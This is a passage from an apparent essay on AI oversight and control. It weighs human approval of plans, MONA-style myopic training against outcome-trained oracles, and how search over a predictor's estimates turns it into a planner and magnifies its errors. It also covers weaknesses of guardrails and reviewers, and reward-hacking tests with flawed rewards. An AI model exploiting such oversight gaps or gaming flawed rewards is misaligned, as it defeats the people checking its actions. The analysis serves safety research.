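Having people carry out a system's plans takes only the last step away from the system, but it still helps because a person can refuse. Checking the actions takes time, however. If a project involves 2,000 actions and each takes three minutes to check, the checking takes 100 hours. A competitor who approves actions without reading them will finish much sooner, but that approval provides no protection.

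Even a careful reader may miss a problem in a plan, because the system has searched for one that works, and a plan that works unusually well may depend on something the reader doesn't understand. MONA has an advantage here because it trains the agent to take steps whose value an overseer can see, whereas an oracle trained on whether its plans succeed isn't rewarded for making them understandable.

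With very little code, a pure predictor can become part of a system that does everything an outcome-directed planner does. The code generates ten million plans, uses the predictor to estimate what each would do, and chooses the one with the highest estimated chance of success. A predictor seems safer on its own because it proposes no plans, but it can be used this way without being changed.

The search also makes the predictor's mistakes matter more. Suppose the predictor wrongly gives one plan in 100,000 a 99% chance of success, while no sound plan gets more than 90%. Someone who asks about ten plans has about a 0.01% chance of seeing one of these mistakes. A search through ten million plans would find about 100 of them and choose one, because it picks the plan with the highest predicted chance of success. The mistakes don't have to be coordinated for this to happen. Bengio and colleagues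 set aside honest, uncoordinated errors and the safety of agents that others build around the predictor, so their theorem doesn't cover this case.

The guardrail could reject some bad plans, but if it relies on the same predictor, it may repeat the mistake that made a plan look good. Independent checks would help, as would considering fewer plans. But a developer who considers fewer plans will also miss some good ones, which brings back part of the trade-off that Yudkowsky predicted, even though the predictor has no goals.

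### Whether the tests were hard enough

The measured losses in capability so far are small or hard to interpret. MONA improved real performance on the programming task, and in the loan task it lost only a forbidden advantage. Both tests used flawed rewards because the researchers wanted to study cheating. Training harder on a flawed reward can make a system worse at the real task, so limiting that training can help. This benefit matters because many rewards outside games are flawed, but the tests don't show how much capability MONA would lose with a correct reward.

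The tasks were also easy to oversee, because a person could usually tell what a good step looked like in basic programming problems, artificial loan applications and a small grid. None of them required a step whose value people would miss, like AlphaGo's 37th move, so they could not have revealed the loss of capability that Farquhar and colleagues themselves expect.

The clearest example of a large loss of capability is AlphaGo Zero, which was far weaker at Go without search. Go is certainly hard enough to be a useful test, but the researchers removed search to measure its value, not to make the program safer. We should also expect outcome-directed reasoning to help most in a game with fully specified rules and an exact score.

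A better test would use problems where people can reliably check the result but can't easily recognise the steps that lead to it, such as finding faster algorithms or proving open conjectures. Researchers could train one copy of a model on results and another on expert approval of each step, using the same amount of computing. They could then give the experts more time or better tools and measure how much the performance gap shrinks. If most of the gap disappears, developers could recover the lost capability through better oversight. If most of it remains, the best results would depend on steps that nobody could have approved in advance, and Yudkowsky's trade-off would be hardest to avoid in those cases.
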